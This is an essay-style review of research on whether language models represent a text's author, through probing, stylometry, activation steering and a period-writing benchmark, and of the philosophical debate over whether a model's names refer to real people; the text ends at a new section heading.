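### Why the writer might matter for prediction

In a 2022 paper, *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas argued that training rewards a model for inferring what kind of person is likely to have written a text. A writer's beliefs, aims and habits affect the whole text, so an early clue to any of them helps to predict what follows. Written as probabilities, the argument is

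$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_a P(a\mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1}\mid a, x_{1:t})$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $a$ stands for a kind of writer. The prediction is an average of what each kind of writer would put next, weighted by how well that kind fits the text.

Suppose half of all texts come from people who choose "whilst" over "while" 80% of the time, and the other half from people who do so 20% of the time. After the first "whilst" in a text, the probability that its writer is in the first group rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that the writer chooses "whilst" the next time is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the word recurs, a model that predicted it with probability 0.68 has a loss of 0.39, compared with 0.69 for a model that still predicts 0.5.

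However, a model could get the same result from the rule that a text which has used "whilst" once will use it again 68% of the time. A model could follow that rule without representing the writer. The same is true of more complicated clues, since a model can in principle learn any number of direct links between features of a text.

The two accounts differ in what should be inside the network. If a model infers a writer, many different clues should feed into one internal state, and that state should affect many later choices, including the text's claims and its wording. Andreas demonstrated this on a small scale by training a network on artificial text from types of writer who held different beliefs. The network's activations encoded the writer's type, but this doesn't show that a model can represent a particular person.

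### One network for each author

Researchers can measure whether an author's habits help a model predict text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small network for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. The networks had the same design as GPT-2 but started from random values, so each learned only from about 643,000 tokens of one author's books.

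The researchers trained a separate network on each of eight authors, leaving out one book by each. They trained every network until its loss fell to 3.0, then measured its loss on all eight held-out books. They did this ten times with randomly chosen books. Every time, each held-out book had the lowest loss under the network trained on its author's other books.

They also used the losses to define a distance between authors. If $L_j(i)$ is the loss of author $j$'s network on author $i$'s book, the distance is

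$$d(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(L_j(i) - L_j(j)\big) + \big(L_i(j) - L_i(i)\big)\Big]$$

The distance between two authors is the average increase in loss when a network trained on one is tested on the other. L. Frank Baum, who created the Oz books, was close to Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series. Jane Austen and Thompson were far apart.

The fifteenth Oz book was originally published under Baum's name, but scholars now generally attribute it to Thompson. Networks trained on Thompson's Oz books had lower loss on this book than networks trained on Baum's, which supports that attribution.

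Memorised text can't explain these results, because the networks had never processed the books they were tested on. Topic is a more plausible explanation, since books by one author often share characters and settings. But both Oz authors wrote about the same imaginary country, and the method also picked the right author for one non-Oz book by each of them.

Stropkay and colleagues then retrained the networks on altered text. When one marker replaced every word except function words, such as "the" and "of", the networks still reliably distinguished their own author from the rest in five of eight cases. They did so in six cases with only the content words, and in three when every word was replaced by its part of speech. Some of the signal is therefore in words that have little to do with topic.

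The period of writing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Baum's Oz books date from 1900 to 1920, the disputed book came out in 1921, and Thompson's other Oz books followed, so any general change in the language of children's books would also make the disputed book look more like hers.

The experiment shows that text carries information about its author and that a network trained on prediction learns this information. The experiment doesn't test the inference Andreas described, because a network trained only on Austen has no other writers to distinguish her from.

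### Excerpts from thirteen books

An ordinary language model learns from many writers, so its activations might show which of them a passage resembles. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into short excerpts of equal length and ran them through Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. They saved the activation at the last token of each excerpt, which could fall anywhere, even in the middle of a word.

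Researchers trained a linear probe on a small language model's activations to distinguish excerpts of George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from excerpts of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. The probe did poorly on very short excerpts and in the first layers, where the activation still reflects mostly the last token. With longer excerpts and deeper layers, it was right more than 90% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in three other small models, and a similar one for Melville and Austen in a model with 14 billion parameters.

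Next they fitted a nonlinear probe to 13 books at once. It identified the right book for 75% of excerpts of 128 tokens. Its mistakes are more interesting than its successes, because it confused books by the same author much more often than books by different authors:

| Author | Books | Confusion within the author's books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melville | *Moby-Dick* (1851), *Pierre* (1852) | 6.6% | 2.1% |
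| Twain | *Roughing It* (1872), *Life on the Mississippi* (1883) | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Austen | *Sense and Sensibility* (1811), *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), *Emma* (1815) | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Woolf | *The Voyage Out* (1915), *Night and Day* (1919) | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Hawthorne | *The Scarlet Letter* (1850), *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851) | 45.6% | 3.3% |

Sarfati and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations encode an author's style. Books by one author are also close in date, so period could produce some of the confusion, but probably not all of it. Melville and Hawthorne were both Americans writing between 1850 and 1852, yet the probe rarely confused either with other authors.

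Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Austen's three novels all concern courtship and marriage in the same social class, although the researchers point out that an author's novels are about different things. Melville's two novels differ much more in subject, and the probe rarely confused them, even though he published them only a year apart.

Two further tests also suggest that content matters. In the first, the researchers shuffled the tokens of each excerpt. The probe for Eliot and Woolf was still right 97% of the time, so it can't have needed sentence structure, and vocabulary may be enough. Suddaby and Ross could usually identify the author of a whole work from its 200 most common words, without a language model. Sarfati and colleagues did not test whether Llama's activations add anything to a similar word count for each excerpt.

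In the second test, they fitted a probe to distinguish Flaubert's novels from Hugo's. It was 79% accurate on the French originals and 82% accurate on English translations of the same novels. They present this as a sign that the geometry of style carries over between languages. But the translators chose the English wording, and names, settings and subject matter survive translation better than style does, so the probe may be relying on those instead.

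The researchers tried to control for both topic and memorised text by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, write new fiction in a nineteenth-century manner on the same six themes. Llama could not have memorised this fiction, and a linear probe could still identify which model had written an excerpt. However, two stories on the same theme, such as infidelity, can have different characters and plots, and the probe could have learned those if its training and test excerpts came from the same stories. Testing the probe on whole stories or novels left out of its training would be a better control.

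### Same field, different authors

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic more strictly. They studied models given extra training to judge whether two passages have the same authors. Each test item had three passages from academic papers: a starting passage, one from a different paper by the same group of authors, and one by other people in the same field. The model should rate the first two as more alike than the first and third.

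In 48 of the items, the authors' second paper was in another field, so topic favoured the wrong answer. Two of the three models still failed on only 4% of these, and the third on 12.5%. Failure rates rose to between 34% and 44% when the rival passage shared at least one author with the starting passage, which would make sense if the models had picked up the habits of individual team members.

The three models had the same design and training data but compared passages differently. One averaged the activations of all the tokens in each passage and compared the averages. Another matched each token in passage $a$ with the most similar token in passage $p$ and added up the similarities:

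$$s(a,p) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i^a, h_j^p)$$

Here $h_i^a$ is the activation at token $i$ of passage $a$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The third model did the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. In a search of a large collection for passages by the same authors, token matching found 48.5% of them within the first 20 results, compared with 12.1% for averaging.

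Yet linear probes could read features of style, such as word length and punctuation, equally well from all the models, even one with no training on authorship. How much of this information a model could use to recognise an author depended on how it compared the passages.

Kulumba and colleagues also used activation patching to find where the authorship signal takes effect. They report layer 10 of 23 for the model that uses averaging and layers 15 and 16 for the other two. These depths are hard to interpret because the intervention, as the researchers describe it, replaces all of one passage's activations at a layer with those of a second passage. The later layers receive no other input, so patching at any layer should reproduce the second passage's result.

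These models had extra training, so they also don't show what an ordinary language model infers about a writer without being asked.

### Human or machine

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied the distinction between human and AI authorship rather than between individual authors. The study used three sets of German texts: chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of newspaper articles, and textbook summaries. Each set included human and AI texts on the same topics. The chat messages had never been published, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

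Laubrock compared linear probes with the models' own answers, which came from the probabilities of the German words for "AI" and "human". The measure of success, $d'$, converts into the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and guessing gives 50%. For the chat messages, the probes typically reached 83%. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 89%, so the activations contained no more than word counts could provide. On newspaper segments, the probes reached about 97%.

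The models' answers were often near chance or below it. After being trained as an assistant, Qwen3-8B scored 24% on the newspaper segments, so it favored the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Such training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across six model families. The models encoded information about authorship but didn't use it properly to answer the question.

The result is also evidence against a single internal marker for AI authorship. Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, and the probes typically scored below 40%. Features that suggest an AI wrote one kind of text can suggest a person wrote another. Similarly, a direction that separates Mary Shelley's novels from other people's might not separate her letters from theirs.

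### Steering towards a style

Interventions can test whether a model uses stylistic information when it writes. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tried to make models rewrite a text in a particular person's style, using a sample of that person's writing. Most of the samples came from Reddit and Twitter users, so the models probably had few or no stored facts about these people.

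For one aspect of style, such as figurative language, they had a model produce contrasting versions of the sample that kept the content but reversed that aspect. They then subtracted the average activation of a contrasting version from that of text in the person's style:

$$s = h(y^{+}) - h(y^{-})$$

The researchers averaged over four such versions to get a direction for that aspect. Because both versions of the sample have the same content, the subtraction should remove most of what is specific to its topic. The researchers then combined the directions for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, and added a multiple of the result to the activations in a block of layers while the model rewrote a new text.

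Asking a model to imitate the sample produced the highest style scores, but largely because the model copied the sample's wording. Qwen3-4B's imitations scored 0.41 for overlap with the sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its steered text scored 0.04. The steered text was also close to the original in length, whereas the output of TinyStyler, a system trained for style transfer, was more than four times as long. Excluding ties, people preferred the steered text to TinyStyler's in 114 of 185 comparisons.

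The advantage over simpler steering was small on some measures. For Reddit, one score for similarity to the target author was 0.665 with the combined direction and 0.660 with a single overall one. Separating what the aspect directions shared from how they differed gave stronger evidence. A different style score was 0.267 with only the shared part, 0.339 when the differences were added, and 0.153 when they were subtracted. The model's output evidently depends on these directions, so they count as representations of stylistic features.

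It is less clear that these directions represent an author. Tran and colleagues call the common part an "authorship backbone", but acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the contrasting versions. They also built every direction from a sample they supplied. The experiment shows that activations can control a style, but not that the model would form the same state by itself while processing an author's text.

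### Writing as someone from the past

A prompt can describe the writer instead of giving a sample of their writing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the past, has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The prompts usually give the type and date of the publication and describe the kind of writer, for example by occupation. Some also name the author. In one, the model has to answer a question about Western education in India as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, might have in 1922.

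The researchers avoided famous authors. To test for memorised text, they removed 60 obscure names from passages in 16 of the books and asked four models to restore them. None of the 240 answers was correct. They also gave GPT-5.4 the questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer. Its score on tasks such as composing a passage or a line of dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the description affected what it wrote.

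The best score on these tasks was 71.7, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on a scale where genuine answers from the period average 90. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. A separate classifier usually dated Astra's text to within about four years of the intended date, but another could still easily distinguish its prose from genuine writing. Underwood and colleagues found that models exaggerate what seems old-fashioned, adding "thees" and "thous" where they don't belong or making female characters too pious.

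Models were better at judging answers than at writing them. When the researchers paired a model's own weak answers with genuine ones, models that reason before answering chose the genuine text between 71% and 84% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the task, since guessing between two options gives 50%, and the researchers had picked answers already known to be poor. Still, the models evidently had information about period writing that they had failed to apply in their own answers. The task may also explain why models did worse in Laubrock's study, where they often misjudged who had written a text, since comparing two passages is probably easier than classifying one alone.

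### From an unsigned page to a name

None of these studies tested whether a model connects the style of a text with the named person who wrote it. The researchers supplied the labels for the probes on novels, and the probes would work just as well with numbers as labels. A model's activations could group all Mary Shelley's pages together without any connection to what the model encodes at the words "Mary Shelley".

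A model can link a writer's prose to her name only if its training text contains the two together, or a chain of facts that leads from one to the other. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818, and the travel book she and Percy Shelley had published the year before was also anonymous. A model trained only on texts published by the time *Frankenstein* appeared might have grouped some of her pages by style, but nothing in print would have connected them to her name.

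Current models have plenty of such text, but this makes it harder to tell why a model names a particular author. If a model names Mary Shelley when given an unsigned page of *Frankenstein*, it may have recognised the novel from a character's name or a memorised phrase and then recalled who wrote it. The parts of the novel that Percy Shelley wrote could help to test this. A model that recognises the book should name Mary for those parts too, while one that responds to writing style should lean towards Percy. But many of his contributions are brief edits, probably too short for a reliable test. Mary's less familiar letters and stories, with names removed, would be more useful.

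Researchers could then look for the link inside the model. For many authors, they could average the activations over unsigned pages to get a vector $h$, and record the activation $n$ at the author's name. They could fit a linear map on some of the authors,

$$\hat{n} = W h + b$$

and apply it to the others. For Mary Shelley, $\hat{n}$ should be closer to the activation at her own name than to those at the names of Percy Shelley and William Godwin. They are the right comparison because they share her period and circle.

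Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model uses the link. If it does, inserting $\hat{n}$ at the "X" in "X's mother was" should move the answer towards "Mary Wollstonecraft". If the model has an entity cell for Mary Shelley, they could also check whether an unsigned page of her writing activates it, as her name does.

There is slightly more evidence on whether models can go from an author's name to a style than from a style to a name. Sarfati and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a novel in the style of Virginia Woolf and compared it with her real prose. A probe on Llama's activations could easily tell the two apart, so the imitation was imperfect, but the probe may only have detected the difference between a human writer and an AI. Measuring whether the imitation is closer to Woolf than to James Joyce would be more informative, as would testing whether changing the activation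 at her name changes the style of what the model writes.

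## Whether the model's names refer to the people

If researchers found a link inside a model between an unsigned page of Mary Shelley's prose and the activation at her name, they would have connected two internal states. It would still be an open question whether the words "Mary Shelley", when the model writes them, refer to the woman who died in 1851. Philosophers were arguing about how names refer long before language models existed, and some of their best-known examples concern people who get credit for someone else's work.

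### Descriptions and chains of use

On the older of the two classic accounts, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. If someone thinks of Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein*, their use of her name refers to whoever wrote that novel. In a more flexible version, the speaker associates several descriptions with the name, some more important than others, and the name refers to whoever fits them best overall. The account explains how people can talk about someone who died before they were born. It would also suit language models, which can supply many descriptions of anyone famous.

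The philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this account in lectures in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic). Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really found the proof. In a retelling by Dayley, Schmidt discusses it only with his friend Gödel and then vanishes, and Gödel publishes the manuscript as his own. On the account Kripke was attacking, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt fits the description. Kripke thought this was clearly wrong, and that they would be referring to Gödel and giving him credit he didn't deserve.

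Kripke also gave a real example, the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who is best known for a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found the axioms first and that Peano credited him in a footnote. If someone's only belief about Peano is that he discovered the axioms, then on the description account their word "Peano" refers to Dedekind. It is more natural to say that they have a false belief about Peano.

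Kripke suggested instead that a name refers through a chain of use. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, divide this account into three parts. Someone first attaches the name to a person, as parents do with a baby. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the end of the chain refers to that person, even if everything the speaker believes about them is false.

The two accounts disagree about a model whose stored facts are wrong. Suppose a model has confused Mary Shelley with her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, so that everything it writes about "Mary Shelley" is true of Wollstonecraft. It writes that Mary Shelley died in 1797. On the description account, the name refers to Wollstonecraft, who did die that year, so the sentence is true. If the model's words belong to a chain of use that goes back to Shelley, the name refers to her, and the sentence is false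 because 1797 is the year she was born. The chain account gives the more natural result, because anyone who noticed the mistake would say the model was wrong about Mary Shelley. Likewise, when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, it made a mistake about Karpathy.

### Luke, the ants and the language model

The chain account helps with models only if their words can belong to such a chain. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that they may. In their version of an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. All he has ever read about Peano is one sentence that wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke's message is still about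 Peano, even though it is false, whereas the ants' trail is not about anyone.

Their argument has five steps:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only substantial belief about Peano is false, he has had no contact with him, and he could not tell him apart from Gödel.
2. Referring to someone therefore doesn't require true beliefs about them, experience of them or an ability to recognise them.
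3. The difference between Luke and the ants is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.
4. A language model's training text comes from that community, so the names in it have the same history.
5. If a model trained on this text also counts as a member of the community, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

The second step is a reply to critics who think a system trained only on strings of words can never connect those words with things in the world. The strings have a history of use, and that history can determine what a name refers to even if the system using the name has no access to it.

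Luke does have some trivial beliefs about Peano, such as that other people call him "Peano". Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have defended descriptions that mention the chain itself, such as "the person from whom this name comes". These would pick out the right man, but only because the chain already leads to him. The belief that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano" doesn't explain the reference either. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this belief could be false too. If everyone at the time had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and the familiar names came later, Luke's "Peano" would still refer to Peano.

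The fifth step is the weakest, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have established that models belong to the community. In its favour, they point out that chatbots use and respond to words in ordinary ways, so they seem closer to Luke than to the ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks isolation from the world rules out reference. It is weaker evidence that a model is a member of the community, because Izzy is a human being with wishes of his own, and in one message he asks to be let out.

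### Information with the wrong facts in it

Cappelen and Dever made a related argument in 2021. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates a loan applicant called Lucie as high risk. They think that what a system's outputs mean depends on its connections with people and things around it, so it is a mistake to search SmartCredit's calculations for what its rating means. Similarly, a banknote's value depends on how people use it, so examining its atoms would not explain why it is valuable.

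However, Cappelen and Dever don't think Kripke's account fits AI systems as it stands. On that account, anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, they start a new chain. SmartCredit has no such intention, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more general account of reference that includes human naming as one case.

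For names, they draw on the British philosopher Gareth Evans. In his view, a speaker associates a body of information with a name, and the name refers to the main source of that information, whether or not the information is true of its source. A simplified version shows how this differs from the description account. Let $w_i$ be the importance of the $i$th piece of information. Each candidate $x$ then has two scores:

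$$\text{fit}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,T_i(x), \qquad \text{source}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,S_i(x)$$

Here $T_i(x)$ is 1 if the information is true of $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $S_i(x)$ is 1 if the information came from $x$ and 0 otherwise. With invented weights, Kripke's story about Schmidt looks like this:

| Information associated with "Gödel" | Weight | True of | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved the incompleteness of arithmetic | 3 | Schmidt | Gödel |
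| Was born in Brünn | 1 | Gödel | Gödel |
| Worked in Princeton | 1 | Gödel | Gödel |

Schmidt scores higher for fit, 3 to Gödel's 2. But all the information came from Gödel, including the false claim that he had found the proof, so Gödel scores 5 for source and Schmidt scores 0. Cappelen and Dever apply this to AI by proposing that a system can refer to the main source of a set of information it received in training. A model could then refer to Mary Shelley even if everything it had stored about her was false.

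On this view, a name can also come to refer to someone else. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later a stranger arrives whom the older villagers mistake for the youth. At first the name still refers to the youth when they use it. As they learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the main source of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him. The same could happen with a model if its developers trained it further on text about a new celebrity with the same name as an earlier one.

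Evans did not think the main source could be found simply by counting. Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that which information matters most depends on what the people interpreting a system care about. They would choose whichever interpretation gives those people the most knowledge. On this view, a model's "Mary Godwin" could refer to the mother for one generation of readers and to the daughter for the next, without any change in the model or its training text. That seems wrong for a historical name. If readers changed their minds about whom an old letter meant by "Mary Godwin", most people would say one of the interpretations was mistaken.

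### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Cappelen and Dever look for a substitute for Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to use a name as their source did, because AI systems seem to lack this intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, keep this requirement and conclude that models cannot refer. They accept that someone like Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him, but only if he has this intention. They argue that words have meaning only when they are used with the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

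For the first of these claims, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a bat used in sport. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. "Mary Godwin" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could refer to the mother or the daughter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have had a different meaning. "Boot", for example, means different things in British and Canadian English. They therefore think an intention is always needed to settle which conventions apply.

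The extension is less convincing than the example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita could overhear the sentence and repeat it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. Her word then means whatever the speaker's word meant, so she needs only to defer to the speaker, not to have a particular kind of bat in mind.

Their claim that models lack intentions does not depend on a demanding idea of intention. A speaker's beliefs about words can be implicit, in the form of internal units that correspond to things and vary with those things' properties. An intention can also be implicit, if such an internal state explains what the speaker says. When Luke reads about Peano, he acquires a concept that he can combine with others and that leads him to use the name. If he later called an aardvark Peano, he would need a second concept for the animal.

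Some of their reasons for denying that models have anything like this apply better to static embeddings than to transformers. They write that a model has one vector for "bat", whichever kind the text is about, and one for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. They argue that if the "Muhammad" vector came mainly from a famous boxer, a chatbot telling a different Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. But in a transformer, only the vector first looked up for a word is the same in every sentence, and the activations computed from it depend on the context. Sakata and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state had separated by layer 8.

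Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that splitting text into tokens destroys information about which units have meaning. Models evidently recover much of it, because Morand and colleagues could often regenerate a whole name from the activation at its last token. But both experiments used names that a model had read, so they don't show that a state for the right person is active when a model is about to write a name.

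Experiments that alter a model's internal states come closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. Suppressing the neuron associated with Barack Obama, or editing the activations around Karl Popper's name, changed what a model wrote about that person. An internal state connected with that person therefore helps explain the model's words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these states correspond to patterns of tokens, not to people. They point out that a transformer would process data about proteins or the brain activity of a fish in the same way, with nothing to indicate what the data was about. But examining Luke's brain wouldn't show that his concept was about Peano either. When they explain why such a concept counts as deferring to a source, they appeal to how the speaker acquired it, by reading a particular text. A model acquires its states from text too. If Luke's history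 can connect his concept with Peano, they need another reason to deny that a model's history can connect its states with people.

They also mention that models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. But an engineer can turn this randomness off, and it would be odd if that gave a model's words a meaning they had lacked before.

The harder part of the objection is that a speaker must intend to use a name as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of this requirement. In the first, Luke must intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. This version is wrong, because he would then be referring to Gödel. In the second, which is more plausible, he must intend the name to refer to whoever its history in his community determines. This intention can't require explicit thoughts about reference, because small children use names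 successfully without them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

To test a chatbot with Kripke's aardvark example, a user could say that she has an aardvark called Napoleon, then ask what Napoleon eats and when Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Sensible answers to both questions would show that the model's use of the name depends on whether the user is continuing the old use or starting a new one, which is the difference Kripke's requirement was meant to capture. They would not satisfy someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own.

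### Accounts without speaker intentions

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) tries to avoid the question of whether models have intentions. He argues that philosophers have mostly tested models against theories of how thoughts get their content, when they should have used theories of how words get theirs. People may have needed intentions to establish the conventions of a language, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs such an intention every time they use it.

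Grindrod first adapts Evans's later work, which treats the information associated with a name as shared by a community. Some members, whom Evans called producers, deal with the named person directly and can add to this information. Others, the consumers, only use what the community has passed on. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers, because they have absorbed the information and can apply it flexibly. This leaves a large difference between a model and a living person's friends, who are producers. The difference between a model and Mary Shelley's modern readers is much smaller, because everyone who knew her is dead and those readers are consumers too.

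Evans still thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because two people can share a name. Grindrod leaves this intention out and suggests that what comes after a name could determine whom it refers to. If a model writes "Mary Godwin" and then mentions the publication of *Frankenstein*, the name would refer to the daughter. But if a model confused the two women and wrote that Mary Godwin, Percy Shelley's wife, had written *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, part of the sentence would fit the daughter and part would fit the mother. Choosing whichever woman fits better would bring back the problem with descriptions, because if the model got enough wrong about one woman, its sentence would count as a true statement about the other.

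Grindrod's other example is the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, which compares words to living things that survive because they do something useful. On her view, people keep repeating a name because it helps speakers and hearers communicate about the same person. A new use of the name has its usual meaning if this function helps explain why it was produced, whatever the speaker had in mind. The function does not help explain the ants' trail, but Grindrod argues that it helps explain a model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people use a word where they do. He doubts that this is true of a program that chooses each word using only the previous one.

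Grindrod claims only that there are plausible theories on which a model's words have meaning without intentions, not that either theory is correct. He acknowledges that words like "that" remain difficult, because their reference often depends on pointing or on what people can see. Names are easier, since a name usually has a history that stays the same wherever the name is used.

### Libraries and new names

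*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that language models are like libraries, which contain many references to Shakespeare but don't intend to refer to him. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology" that, like printing, passes on what people have written. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of the biography. Even if a page is photocopied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald call the reference of names in such copies derivative.

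An obvious difficulty is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a simple program that takes a sentence from its data and replaces each name with another. It might combine the structure of a sentence about Shakespeare with a name from another text to produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale, because the models generally produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

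Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistics. If English words had always had different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, training would have produced the same model. This is true, but a photocopier would also have produced the same pages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful because copying preserves the original meaning. The important question is therefore whether a model preserves enough of that meaning when it recombines words, not whether it can detect the meaning.

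Names that a model invents are a more serious problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight" as someone who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet supporting the third estate (the commoners of France), served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this person to be Maximilien Robespierre. If no earlier text used "Marion Starlight" for him, the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training data.

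The descriptions narrow down whom the name could refer to but do not settle it. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also served on the Committee and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, wrote the most famous pamphlet about the third estate. Robespierre is still the best guess, but if the name refers to him even where the description is wrong, something other than the description must connect it with him. The simplest explanation is that the model had chosen Robespierre and intended the name for him. The model may instead have chosen nobody in particular and only made each new fact fit the ones it had already written.

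Researchers could test this on an open model by taking the activation at the first "Starlight", before any of the facts, and inserting it at the "X" in "X was born in the town of". If this made the model more likely to answer Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, but not Decize, Saint-Just's birthplace, the model would already have been representing Robespierre when it introduced the name. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the choice at another token.

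A defender of the library view could look for a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **People who rate the model's answers in training:** models without this training seem able to produce meaningful text too.
- **The developers:** one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
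- **The user:** a program could generate the same prompt by chance, and they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader:** a reader could understand words blown into the sand by the wind equally well, but those words refer to nothing.

The reply about users depends on the intuition that the new name refers to someone even when the prompt is an accident. A defender of the library view who thinks that the user's request gives the name its reference could deny this. The defender could also say that most of a model's words refer derivatively but its invented names do not refer at all. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge this option, but they consider it a drawback to deny that apparently meaningful text has a meaning.

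Lederman and Mahowald prefer to take the example as some evidence that models have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Saying that a falling apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to an explanation in terms of gravity, but saying that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre might help predict how it would answer many further questions. If interpretationism is right, invented names also help to answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye. But the theory is disputed, and Lederman and Mahowald assumed, without testing it, that models could do such tasks reliably.

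### When internal structure matters

On the simplest chain account, probing results are irrelevant to whether a familiar name refers. Suppose two models learn from the same text, and researchers can read Mary Shelley's year of death from one model's activations but find nothing about her in the other's. If both models count as members of the community, both use her name to refer to her. A model that says Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* has made a false statement about Percy, even if only word associations produced it.

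A model could store facts about Daphne Barrington, a film director whom Berglund and colleagues invented, in the same form as facts about a real director. No probe would then show that only one of the names refers to someone, because that depends on how each name came to be used.

A model's internal structure matters more when a name's history leads to more than one person. The training text contains chains from "Mary Godwin" to both mother and daughter, and something has to determine which chain a particular use belongs to. In a human speaker, this is normally an intention. In a model, it could be the activation that leads it to write the name, if that activation differs according to which woman the text is about. Evans's account raises a similar question, because a name's main source depends on which pieces of information belong together, and a model might keep the facts about the two women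 separate or mix them up. An invented name like "Marion Starlight" has no earlier chain, so the model's internal state may be the best evidence of whom the name refers to, if it refers to anyone.

Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that every use of a name requires an intention should care about a model's internal structure in all these cases, including the easy ones. Their definition of an implicit intention concerns how internal states lead to words, which researchers can investigate with interventions. Someone who accepts the chain account doesn't need such experiments for most names, but reaches a weaker conclusion, because a speaker can refer to someone without knowing much about them. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model could refer to Mary Shelley without representing anything about her life or work.

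## When an encoding counts as understanding

Even if a model's words refer to Mary Shelley, whether it understands anything about her depends on its internal states and what they do.

### Three conditions and a test for each

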